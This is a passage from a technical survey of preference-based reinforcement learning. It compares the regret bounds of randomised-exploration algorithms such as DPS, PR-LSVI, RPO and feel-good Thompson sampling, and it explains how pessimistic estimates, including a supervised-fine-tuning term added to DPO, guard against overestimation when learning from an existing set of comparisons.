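up to logarithmic factors. The exponential factor no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$, but it is still there. For $d = 10$ and $R = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes the second only after about $2\times10^{22}$ rounds. At $R = 2$ it takes about 6.6 million. Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtained a bound of the same form for linear rewards with a second term of $\kappa d^3$, which is smaller unless $d$ is very large compared with $\kappa R^2$.

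Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm requires heavy computation, since each round involves an exact search over all options and all plausible reward functions. They outline a gradient-based approximation for neural reward models, but they do not test it, and the guarantee does not cover it.

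## Randomised exploration: acting on a sampled reward

Optimistic rules for sequential tasks need the most uncertain pair of policies, and nobody knows how to find it efficiently. Randomised exploration avoids the search. In each round the agent draws one plausible reward function at random and plans as if it were true. With linear rewards, the draw is a weight vector

$$\tilde\theta_t \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_t,\ \rho_t^2 V_t^{-1}\big),$$

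which is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and varies most in the directions that the agent has measured least. The agent finds the best policy for $\tilde\theta_t$, runs it, asks for a comparison, updates the estimate and draws again. The standard case is Thompson sampling, which draws from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of rewards given a prior and the answers so far.

A weight vector gives each state-action pair a reward, so dynamic programming works again. In the earlier two-room example, the uncertainty bonus failed because the best action in one room depended on the policy's action in the other. With a sampled weight, the agent turns right in both rooms if the weight is positive and left in both if it is negative. It always follows one of the two most informative policies, even though it chooses its action in each room separately.

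Random draws also lead the agent to try the neglected option C in the example with options A, B and C. The agent estimated C to be 1 worse than B, with an error bar of 1.23. If the standard deviation of the draw equals the error bar, C comes out ahead of B in 21% of draws, so the agent tries it in about one round out of five. Option A, estimated to be 0.5 worse than B with an error bar of 0.10, comes out ahead about once in three million draws.

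### How often a draw is optimistic

A sampled reward is optimistic if the highest value any policy achieves under it is at least the true value of the best policy. The agent does not need an optimistic draw in every round, but the probability of one must not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose there is a single feature, and its true weight lies at the upper end of the error bar. A Gaussian draw whose standard deviation equals the error bar is at least that large with probability 16%, whether the error bar is 1 or 0.001.

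With many features, the posterior alone is too narrow to guarantee this. Suppose the agent has underestimated each of 25 feature weights by one standard error, and the errors are independent and equally large. An option that has all 25 features in equal measure is then $\sqrt{25} = 5$ standard errors better than estimated. The posterior draw for this option's value has a standard deviation of only one standard error, so it reaches the true value about once in 3.5 million draws. Multiplying the noise by $\sqrt{25}$ brings the probability back to 16%. The radius $\rho_t$ already contains this factor of $\sqrt d$, because it has to cover errors in all $d$ directions at once.

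However, noise of this size enters in every direction, so the draw typically lies about $\rho_t\sqrt d$ from the estimate, well outside the confidence set. The regret bound grows by the same factor of $\sqrt d$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that work from 2025 removes the extra factor for certain linear bandits, under assumptions that do not carry over directly to comparisons of trajectories.

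Their proof for sequential tasks extends the argument from one option to all policies. Let $\phi(\pi)$ again be the average features of a policy, and let

$$\Delta_t(\theta) = \max_\pi\,\langle\theta, \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_t')\rangle$$

be the largest possible improvement on the comparator $\pi_t'$ if the weights were $\theta$.

1. As a maximum of linear functions, $\Delta_t$ is convex, so it reaches its highest value over the confidence ellipsoid at a point on the boundary.
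2. Everywhere beyond the tangent plane at that point, $\Delta_t$ is at least as high. A Gaussian draw lands there with probability 16%. The proof uses the simpler lower bound $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})$, or 8.6%.
3. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, any such draw is optimistic.
4. The loss of the policy $\pi_t$ is at most

$$\big[\Delta_t(\theta^*) - \Delta_t(\tilde\theta_t)\big] + \langle\tilde\theta_t-\theta^*,\ \phi(\pi_t)-\phi(\pi_t')\rangle,$$

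plus any planning error. The second term is at most of order $\rho_t\sqrt d$ times the uncertainty of the pair. The first is zero or negative when the draw is optimistic. In other rounds it is at most of the same order as the average uncertainty of the pair divided by 0.086, which costs a factor of about 12.

The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the sum of the uncertainties over all rounds.

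Step 2 requires a comparator that does not depend on the current draw. If the agent ran the policy for $\tilde\theta_t$ twice, the improvement under the sampled reward would be zero for every draw, however much better the best policy was. The previous round's policy meets the requirement because the agent chose it before drawing the new noise. This choice also simplifies the analysis, because each policy serves once as the new option and once as the comparator. Apart from the first and last rounds, the total loss of the comparators therefore equals that of the new policies.

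### Dueling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses two independent draws instead. Its algorithm, DPS, is for tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each state–action pair has a feature that counts the visits to it, so $d = SA$. The agent keeps one probability distribution over rewards and another over the environment's transition probabilities. In each round it draws from both, plans the best policy for that draw, and repeats this to get a second policy. The two policies often differ while the distributions are wide, and both approach the best policy as the distributions narrow.

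To turn comparisons into rewards, DPS codes each answer as $+\frac12$ or $-\frac12$ and regresses it on the difference in visit counts. This is correct if the rater's preference probability is linear in the reward gap, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and episodes of fixed length. It concerns Bayesian regret, which averages over problems drawn from the prior. With high probability, this regret grows at an asymptotic rate of

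$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $T$ counts single steps in the environment instead of rounds.

The proof bounds the information ratio, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by how much the round reveals about the best policy. If this ratio is bounded, the agent can incur a large expected loss only in rounds that reveal a lot about the best policy. Novoseller and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most $SA/2$ in the limit, once the agent has learned the environment. They chose this method because standard proofs for linear bandits assume that the agent learns from every feature vector on which it incurs regret. Here the agent incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from their difference.

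The theorem does not give the time the agent needs to reach this rate. In simulations where a program acted as the rater, Novoseller and colleagues found DPS competitive with posterior sampling on the true rewards. One of their tasks was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which a small reward is nearby and a large one is hard to reach. Most versions of DPS did better there with a moderately noisy rater than with a nearly perfect one, because a rater that rarely errs makes it harder for the agent to move away from the small reward.

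### PR-LSVI: noise on rewards and on values

Wu and Sun gave the first algorithm for comparisons with both a regret bound for every problem in its class and a polynomial running time. PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomised least-squares value iteration) works in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in $d$ known features of a state and action. Tasks with finitely many states are a special case with $d = SA$. A round of PR-LSVI goes as follows:

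1. The agent computes the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_t$ from the comparisons so far.
2. It draws reward weights from a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta_t$ with covariance $\sigma_r^2V_t^{-1}$, where $\sigma_r$ is of order $\sqrt{d(\kappa+B^2)}$ and $B$ again bounds the length of the weights. $V_t$ contains feature differences of whole trajectories, which are all that the rater has judged, yet the drawn weights assign a reward to each single step.
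3. It works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$, it uses past experience to regress the value of the next state on the features of the current state and action. It then adds Gaussian noise to the regression weights. This noise depends on a separate design matrix, built from single steps, because its purpose is to explore the environment.
4. It overrides predictions for state–action pairs whose uncertainty is too high, as described below.
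5. The new policy $\pi_t$ picks the action with the highest sum of sampled reward and predicted future value. The comparator is $\pi_{t-1}$.
6. The agent runs both policies and asks the rater only if the sampled rewards disagree enough about the two trajectories.

The override in step 4 is necessary because noise can produce far too high values for rarely visited pairs, and each error feeds into the predictions for earlier steps. When uncertainty is above a threshold, the agent replaces the predicted future value with $H-h$, the most it can still earn. Below half that threshold it keeps the prediction, and in between it blends the two. Simply capping every prediction at its maximum would introduce bias, because near the top of the range it would cut off the high draws and keep the low ones. Wu and Sun point out that this bias breaks the proof.

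The upper threshold in the theorem is $1/\big(d^{5/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}\big)$. With 10 features, 10 steps and $\kappa+B^2 = 10$, a state–action pair with its own feature stays above this threshold for about a billion visits. Until then, the agent assumes the pair leads to the highest possible future value. With any realistic amount of data, almost all exploration of the environment therefore comes from this rule rather than from the noise.

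Theorem 4.2 (2023) assumes a rater with a known preference curve whose slope is at least $1/\kappa$. If the query threshold is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa+B^2)\,T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}(\kappa+B^2)^{3/2}.$$

In the same example the second term is about $3\times10^{15}$, more than the agent could lose in its first $10^{14}$ rounds. The theorem therefore shows that efficient learning from comparisons is possible in principle, but its bound is too large to be informative for runs of practical length. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the bound's dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose. The running time is polynomial for a Bradley–Terry rater and finitely many actions, because the likelihood is then easy to maximise and the agent can check every action.

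They also point out a practical advantage of comparing the current policy with a slightly older one. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic, so comparing them reveals less. Using a slightly older policy for one of the trajectories keeps some difference between them while the policy is still changing.

### PbTS: posterior draws for nonlinear models

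PbTS (preference-based Thompson sampling), from the same paper, does not assume linear features. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions and a prior over environment models, draws one of each from the posterior in every round, and computes the best policy for that pair. The comparator is again the policy from the previous round.

PbTS needs no extra noise because its guarantee is for Bayesian regret. Given the data so far, the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution, so the value of the agent's policy $\pi_t$ under the sampled model equals, on average, the value of the best policy under the true one. The expected loss is therefore the average amount by which the value of $\pi_t$ under the sampled model exceeds its value under the true one. This difference comes partly from errors about the environment and partly from errors about the reward.

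Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so they do not reveal the reward error on $\pi_t$ alone. The agent can subtract the error on the comparator to get an error in a reward difference. It fixed the comparator before sampling the reward, so the comparator has the same expected value under the sampled and true rewards, and the subtraction does not change the expected loss.

Let $D_e$ and $D_r$ be the eluder dimensions of the environment class and of the class of reward differences between trajectories, and $N_e$ and $N_r$ the numbers of functions needed to approximate these classes. With a query threshold of order $1/\sqrt T$, the Bayesian regret in Theorem 5.4 is of order

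$$H^2D_e\sqrt{T\log N_e} + \kappa D_r\sqrt{T\log N_r}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This version of the eluder dimension adds up absolute differences instead of squares, and it is never larger than the usual one. For linear rewards the second term becomes $\kappa d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, with a full factor of $\kappa$ where PR-LSVI has roughly its square root.

An average over the prior can hide poor results on problems that are unlikely under the prior. The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for neural networks. Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, which fits several models to random variations of the data and treats each fit as a draw from the posterior.

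### RPO: handing the planning to an oracle

Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, leaves planning to an RL oracle. The agent adds noise only to the reward, and the environment no longer has to be linear. In each round, the agent samples a reward parameter $\tilde\theta_t$ and calls the oracle for a policy within $1/\sqrt T$ of optimal for that reward. It then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

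The variant for low regret centres the draw on the estimate $\hat\theta_t$, while the variant for pure exploration centres it on zero. In the earlier example, the agent has asked 24 questions about politeness and none about accuracy. The estimated weights are 1.1 for politeness and, say, 0 for accuracy. With a radius of 1, the draws have standard deviations of 0.2 for politeness and 1 for accuracy. In the first variant, nearly every draw gives politeness a positive weight, while accuracy gets a positive weight in half of the draws and a negative one in the rest. Successive policies therefore differ in accuracy in about half of the rounds, and the comparisons measure the weight on accuracy, which the agent does not yet know. In the second variant, half of the draws also give politeness a negative weight, although the agent already knows that the rater dislikes rude responses.

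Both theorems (2025) assume a Bradley–Terry rater, linear rewards, and bounded features and weights. With high probability, the first variant has regret of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This improves the dependence on $d$ in PR-LSVI from $d^3$ to $d^{3/2}$, though with the help of the oracle. The second variant may lose a constant amount in every round. At the end, it averages the estimates $\hat\theta_t$ from all rounds and asks the oracle for a policy that is good for the average. This policy has suboptimality of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, so a target of $\epsilon$ takes about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. For $d = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is about 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

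Pure exploration works because planning with a reward drawn from a distribution centred on zero approximately solves the search that makes optimism intractable. With probability at least 8.6%, the chosen policy's improvement on the comparator under the sampled reward is at least $\rho_t$ times the uncertainty of the most uncertain policy. Since the draw is rarely longer than about $\rho_t\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, the chosen policy must then have at least about $1/\sqrt d$ of the largest possible uncertainty. The agent thus accepts a comparison that is less informative than the ideal one but that an ordinary planner can find.

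The oracle has to be accurate for every reward that the agent might draw, including some that no designer would choose. Common training methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) work well in practice but do not guarantee this accuracy for neural networks. An oracle that learns by trial and error also typically needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, so the required accuracy of $1/\sqrt T$ takes about $T$ episodes per call and $T^2$ over the whole run. For 10,000 comparisons, this comes to 100 million episodes times a factor for the size of the environment. The regret bound does not count the agent's losses in these episodes, which are acceptable in a fast simulator but not for a robot that can break.

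### Adding optimism to the posterior

The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from making the noise large enough for the sampled reward to be optimistic in any direction. Ordinary Thompson sampling can fail because it does not pick optimistic models often enough. For learners that observe rewards, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed another remedy, which is to make these models more probable in the posterior.

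Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted the idea to one-step problems in which the available options change from round to round. Let $\phi_k(a)$ be the features of option $a$ in round $k$, and let $a_k$ and $a_k'$ be the two options that the agent compared. The agent draws the weights for its first option from

$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac14\mathcal L_t(\theta) + \mu\sum_{k<t}\max_a\,\langle\theta, \phi_k(a)-\phi_k(a_k')\rangle\Big),$$

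where $p_0$ is the prior and $\mathcal L_t$ the negative log-likelihood of the answers. For the second option it makes an independent draw from the same formula with $a_k$ in place of $a_k'$. The sum favours weights under which some option would have beaten the other side's choice by a wide margin. Li and Yan's optimistic fit has a similar form, but it picks the single best reward function where this method draws one at random.

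The theorem sets $\mu = 1/(10e^B\sqrt T)$, so the feel-good term has a weak effect. Suppose $B = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, and two weight vectors explain all the answers equally well, but one predicts an improvement that is larger by 1 in every round. The feel-good term makes that vector 1.4 times as probable as the other after 1,000 rounds, and 40 times as probable after 10,000. A few answers that contradict the larger prediction outweigh this effect.

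Li and colleagues assume a Bradley–Terry rater, linear rewards, features of length at most 1 and a smooth prior. Under these assumptions, their method's expected regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, without the extra $\sqrt d$. The proof of this bound relies on the two draws being independent given the data so far. The weights behind one option then carry no information about the other option, so each feel-good term can be averaged separately. They also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate when the options in each round fill the whole unit ball.

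The rate omits a factor of $e^B$ that appears in the detailed theorem in the appendix. Rewards can differ by up to $R = 2B$, so this factor is $e^{R/2}$, or roughly $\sqrt\kappa$. The regret is therefore of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, and the upper and lower bounds match only if one treats $R$ as a constant. The 2026 bound by Ben Yahmed and colleagues removes the factor from the leading term.

To sample from this distribution, Li and colleagues take many small gradient steps and add noise to each. The regret bound does not cover this procedure because it assumes exact samples. The feel-good term can also give the distribution several peaks, which can make sampling harder. In simulations with 32 options, up to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, their algorithm had lower regret than three optimistic ones. It also did well with $\mu = 0$, which is ordinary Thompson sampling, so the feel-good term may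 matter mainly for the worst cases that the proof has to cover.

### Starting from an imperfect rater's data

Developers rarely start with no comparisons at all. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combine an existing dataset with online exploration and aim for a good final policy instead of low regret. They describe the rater with two numbers. Knowledge $\nu$ determines how close the rater's own weights $\vartheta$ are to the true ones, with $\vartheta\sim\mathcal N(\theta^*, I/\nu^2)$. Decisiveness $c$ determines how consistently the rater acts on them:

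$$P(\tau\succ\tau') = \sigma\big(c\,\langle\vartheta, \phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\rangle\big).$$

A larger $c$ acts like a larger gap in reward. A decisive rater with little knowledge answers consistently according to the wrong reward, and collecting more answers does not correct this. An agent that knows $\nu$ can account for this error by staying uncertain about $\theta^*$ even when it has learned $\vartheta$ well.

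Their algorithm, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), uses the existing comparisons to update its prior. It then proceeds much like DPS, with two independent draws and two policies per round, and returns the best policy for the most probable model at the end. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ online rounds, Theorem 4.4 bounds the Bayesian suboptimality by the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,S^2AH^3}{T}}$$

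up to logarithmic factors. Here $p$ bounds the probability that a policy estimated from the existing data alone is not good enough, and it falls exponentially with the number of existing comparisons.

This exponential improvement can hold only for data that include good behaviour, because more comparisons of poor options reveal nothing about a good one. The formula for $p$ includes the number of comparisons and the rater's error rate, but no measure of coverage. The printed bound on the error rate also falls as the rater's knowledge decreases, when it should rise, probably because of a sign error.

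Exact posteriors are intractable here too, so the practical version of PSPL uses bootstrapping. For each draw, it keeps each online comparison with probability 75% and each existing one with probability 60%, randomly shifts the prior, and finds the most probable model for this altered problem. It needs values for $c$ and $\nu$, and Agnihotri and colleagues propose estimating them when they are unknown.

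In RiverSwim and a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, PSPL had lower regret than DPS and an optimistic algorithm. DPS also started from the existing data, but the optimistic algorithm did not, so only the comparison with DPS tests the method itself. More decisive and more knowledgeable simulated raters reduced the regret further.

### Regret bounds side by side

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, except in the row for DPS. PSPL is missing because its theorem bounds suboptimality.

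| Algorithm | Exploration | Setting | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021 | Optimistic | Known environment | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | No efficient search known |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021 | Optimistic | Unknown environment, finitely many states | $\kappa d\sqrt T + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ | No efficient search known |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Optimistic | Linear preferences and environment | $d_e\sqrt{HT}+d_p\sqrt T$ | No efficient search known |
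| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, 2026 | Optimistic | One step | $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$ | No efficient method for general rewards |
| DPS, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019 | Randomised | Finitely many states, linear preference curve | $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$ | Efficient |
| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun, 2023 | Randomised | Linear environment | $d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa+B^2)T}$ + a constant | Polynomial time |
| PbTS, Wu and Sun, 2023 | Randomised | General classes | $H^2D_e\sqrt{T\log N_e}+\kappa D_r\sqrt{T\log N_r}$ | Needs exact posteriors |
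| Feel-good sampling, Li and colleagues, 2024 | Randomised | One step | $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | Approximate sampling |
| RPO, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2025 | Randomised | Any environment with an RL oracle | $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$ | Polynomial time with the oracle |

Several rows are not directly comparable. DPS and PbTS bound regret averaged over a prior. The DPS rate holds only in the limit and is stated in steps, which converts to $2S\sqrt{AHT\log A}$ in rounds of two episodes each. Chen and colleagues measure regret as lost winning probability, and their row has no $\kappa$ because the preference probabilities themselves are linear. In the two one-step rows, the agent does not have to learn an environment.

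RPO is closest to the first row, since neither bound includes a term for learning the environment. RPO's bound is lower whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $d$. At $d = 10$ and $R = 1$, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ is 71 for RPO and 51 for the optimistic algorithm. At $R = 10$, it is about 4,700 for RPO and 220,000 for the optimistic algorithm. The advantage at large $R$ comes from the narrower confidence set, which an optimistic algorithm could also use.

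The bounds for PR-LSVI and the second row both account for having to learn the environment. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $R = 1$ and a separate feature for each state–action pair, the optimistic bound is about $170{,}000\sqrt T$. The PR-LSVI bound is more than $2\times10^{10}\sqrt T$, even without the factor $\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$ and the constant term.

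## Pessimism: learning from comparisons already collected

An agent that gathers its own data can recover from overestimating an option, because trying the option soon corrects the estimate. A fixed dataset provides no new comparisons to correct an overestimate, so the error carries over into the final policy.

Suppose a dataset compares two responses, A and B, with a standard response worth 0, and rewards are known to lie between −2 and 2. A won 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and B won its only one. The maximum likelihood estimate is 1.0 for A and, because B never lost, the limit of 2 for B, so the agent picks B. But a response worth −1 wins a single comparison 27% of the time, so B may well be worse than A. This kind of error becomes more likely with more options. If the dataset contains 20 responses worth −1, each compared once, the probability that at least one wins is 99.8%.

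A pessimistic agent subtracts the error bar from each estimate. With one feature per response, $\lambda = 1$ and a confidence radius of 4, the error bar is 0.13 for A and 2.83 for B. The lower bounds are 0.87 and −0.83, so the agent picks A. An optimistic agent would add the same error bars and pick B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same reversal for learners that observe rewards, where pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty at each state and action and an optimistic method adds a bonus. When the rater has judged only whole trajectories, the penalty has to apply to whole policies.

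### One lucky win among four options

Zhu and colleagues prove that the plain estimate can fail no matter how large the dataset is. Their example (Theorem 3.9, 2023) has four options with two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$, all with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
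| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | One, with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

The many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ measure the second weight, and the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ measures the first. The worse option, $a_2$, wins that single comparison with probability 27%. The fit then makes the first weight positive, so $a_1$ appears better than $a_4$ although it is worse by 1. Further comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$. It approaches 0.27 for large $n$, which is the probability of the wrong result times the loss of 1.

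Their pessimistic estimate scores each policy by

$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\hat\theta,\ \phi(\pi)-v\rangle - \rho\,\|\phi(\pi)-v\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a reference feature vector, and $\hat\theta$, $V$ and $\rho$ are the estimate, design matrix and confidence radius for the full dataset. Comparisons cannot measure a feature that all options share, so without a reference every option would incur a huge penalty for it.

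With $v = \phi(a_3)$, a radius of 4 and 1,000 comparisons of the first pair, the lower bound is 0 for $a_3$ and about −0.03 for $a_4$. After an upset, the lower bound for $a_1$ is about −1.4, so the agent picks $a_3$ and loses only 0.1. Once the first pair has more than about 1,600 comparisons, the lower bound for $a_4$ is higher than the one for $a_3$.

Theorem 3.2 assumes a Bradley–Terry rater and a linear reward with bounded features and weights. For a suitable $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the highest lower bound has suboptimality of at most the order of

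$$C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \sqrt n\,\|\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The coverage term $C$ measures how well the data determine the value of the best policy relative to the reference. If the dataset grows while its proportions stay the same, $C$ stays about constant. In the example, $C$ is close to 1 even though nobody compared $a_4$ with anything, because $a_4$ and $a_3$ differ in the same direction as $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the dataset measures that direction well.

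The proof splits the loss into three parts, with all values taken relative to the reference:

1. The true value of $\pi^*$ exceeds its lower bound by at most twice its error bar.
2. The lower bound of $\pi^*$ is no higher than that of the chosen policy, because the agent picked the policy with the highest lower bound.
3. The lower bound of the chosen policy is no higher than its true value, as long as the true weights lie in the confidence set.

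Only the uncertainty about $\pi^*$ remains, however badly the data cover other policies. The argument works with any valid confidence set, so using the narrower ellipsoid of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025) would replace $\kappa$ with $\sqrt\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can guarantee less than the order of $C\sqrt{d/n}$ on all problems with coverage $C$, so the dependence on $C$, $d$ and $n$ is the best possible. This lower bound does not contain $\kappa$.

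In a simulation of the four options, run 100 times at each dataset size from 10 to 500 comparisons, the plain estimate converged in the directions the data covered, but the policy based on it stayed poor. The pessimistic policy got closer to optimal as the number of comparisons grew.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example belongs to $a_2$. With that reference, $a_2$ has a lower bound of 0, while $a_3$ and $a_4$ have error bars of about 2.8 whichever way the single comparison went. The agent therefore picks $a_2$ or, with enough data, $a_1$, and loses at least 1. This does not contradict the theorem, because $C$ now grows like $\sqrt n$. The reference has a lower bound of 0 by construction, so the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least as good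 as the reference, which is a weak guarantee if the reference is poor.

### General rewards and a single target policy

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of linear rewards. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in a given class whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then returns the policy that does best under the worst reward function in this set:

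$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r}\ \big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\big).$$

The reference is now a distribution $\mu$ over trajectories. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu$ to the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons, which ensures that the new policy is no worse than the behaviour on that side.

To define coverage, let $e_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the error that a candidate reward $r$ makes about the gap between two trajectories. For a target policy $\pi$, the coverage coefficient is

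$$C(\pi) = \max_r\ \frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\mu}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}},$$

or 0 if this is negative. The numerator is the error in judging the target, and the denominator is the typical error on pairs like those in the dataset. If $C(\pi)$ is infinite, some wrong reward function can fit the answers perfectly and still misjudge the target.

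Theorem 1 (2023) assumes a known preference curve, a known environment, bounded rewards and a class that contains the true reward. If $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy falls short of the target by at most the order of

$$C(\pi)\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The guarantee applies to any target policy that the data cover, including the best one if they cover it, and the agent does not need to know the target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that standard guarantees without pessimism require data that cover all policies, because an error about any of them could mislead the agent.

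If the agent must also estimate the transition probabilities, FREEHAND takes the worst case over the plausible ones too. This adds a term proportional to $HR/\sqrt n$ and a second coverage coefficient, for single steps. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise requires data that cover both the feature differences between trajectories and the features of single steps. If rewards were observed, covering the features of single steps would be enough.

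Zhan and colleagues call the planning step computationally hard in general. For linear rewards in a known environment with finitely many states, it is easier than the optimistic search. A policy's average features are a linear function of how often it visits each state and action, so subtracting a norm from the estimated value gives a concave function of these frequencies, which convex optimisation can maximise. An optimistic agent adds the norm instead and must maximise a convex function, which can have many local maxima.

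### Why trajectory comparisons need better coverage

Suppose an episode has two steps and the agent goes left or right at each. The dataset contains only comparisons between the trajectories left–right and right–left. In one possible world, each left turn earns 1 and each right turn earns 0; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Both trajectories are worth 1 in both worlds, so a Bradley–Terry rater prefers each with probability 1/2, and no number of these comparisons can show whether left–left or right–right is worth 2. In at least one of the worlds, the agent's expected return must therefore be at least 1 below the optimum. A learner that observed the reward of each step could tell which world it was in after one episode.

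Zhan and colleagues use this construction to prove their Theorem 2. Every action that the best policy takes appears in the data at the right step, so single steps are well covered, but the best trajectory never appears. If trajectories are at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ times as likely under the best policy as in the data, the worst-case suboptimality is at least of order $\sqrt{(C_{\mathrm{tr}}-1)/n}$ for large $n$ (Theorem 3).

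The ratio for trajectories can be far larger than the ratio for steps. If the data come from a policy that picks left or right at random, and the target policy always goes left, the ratio is 2 for each step but $2^H$ for the trajectory, or about a billion for 30 steps. A reward that is a sum over steps removes most of this problem. With one unknown weight per step and both trajectories drawn at random, the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is at most $\sqrt{H/2}$, or about 3.9 for 30 steps. For arbitrary trajectory rewards it can reach $\sqrt{(2^{30}-1)/2}$, or about 23,000. The two-step left–right example fails despite additive rewards because its data always change both steps together.

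*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) continues this work, assuming that the data cover a single policy. It also considers objectives that depend nonlinearly on a trajectory's outcome, for which learning may require an intractable amount of data.

Raters can instead compare single actions, but they must then judge each action by the total reward it would lead to under optimal play. Zhan and colleagues give a guarantee for this case that depends on how much a single action can change that total (the advantage). This can be much smaller than the reward range of whole trajectories, which also makes $\kappa$ smaller. The method simply picks the action with the highest estimate. The guarantee requires that the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, that the second action in each comparison range over all alternatives, and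 that near-ties between actions be rare. Zhu and colleagues explain that pessimism is difficult here because the answers bound the value of an action followed by optimal play, but a lower bound for a policy requires the value of the action followed by that policy.

### Pessimism as a supervised loss

For neural networks, the constraint that $r$ must stay in the confidence set is awkward. Zhan and colleagues replace it with a penalty for explaining the answers badly. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses the same form with a KL penalty:

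$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\Big\{\mathcal L(r) + \alpha\Big(J_\beta(\pi;r) - \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner minimisation selects a reward that fits the answers well but under which the policy performs poorly relative to the baseline. Zhan and colleagues suggest alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward.

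A simpler method follows if one may swap the maximum and the minimum, as is possible when the reward class is convex and bounded. The best policy for a given $r$ then has the closed form behind DPO, and the steps that led to the optimistic VPO loss now give

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the VPO objective of Cen and colleagues with the sign of the extra term reversed and the baseline used as the calibration policy. If the baseline responses come from the dataset, the extra term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses. Adding that loss to DPO therefore makes the method pessimistic. The subtitle of *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, "Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer", refers to this result.

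In the earlier VPO example, raters had compared only A with B, and the optimistic sign raised the probability of the untried response C from 1% to more than 99%. With the pessimistic sign and the reference model as baseline, the best policy is the reference model, so C stays at 1%.

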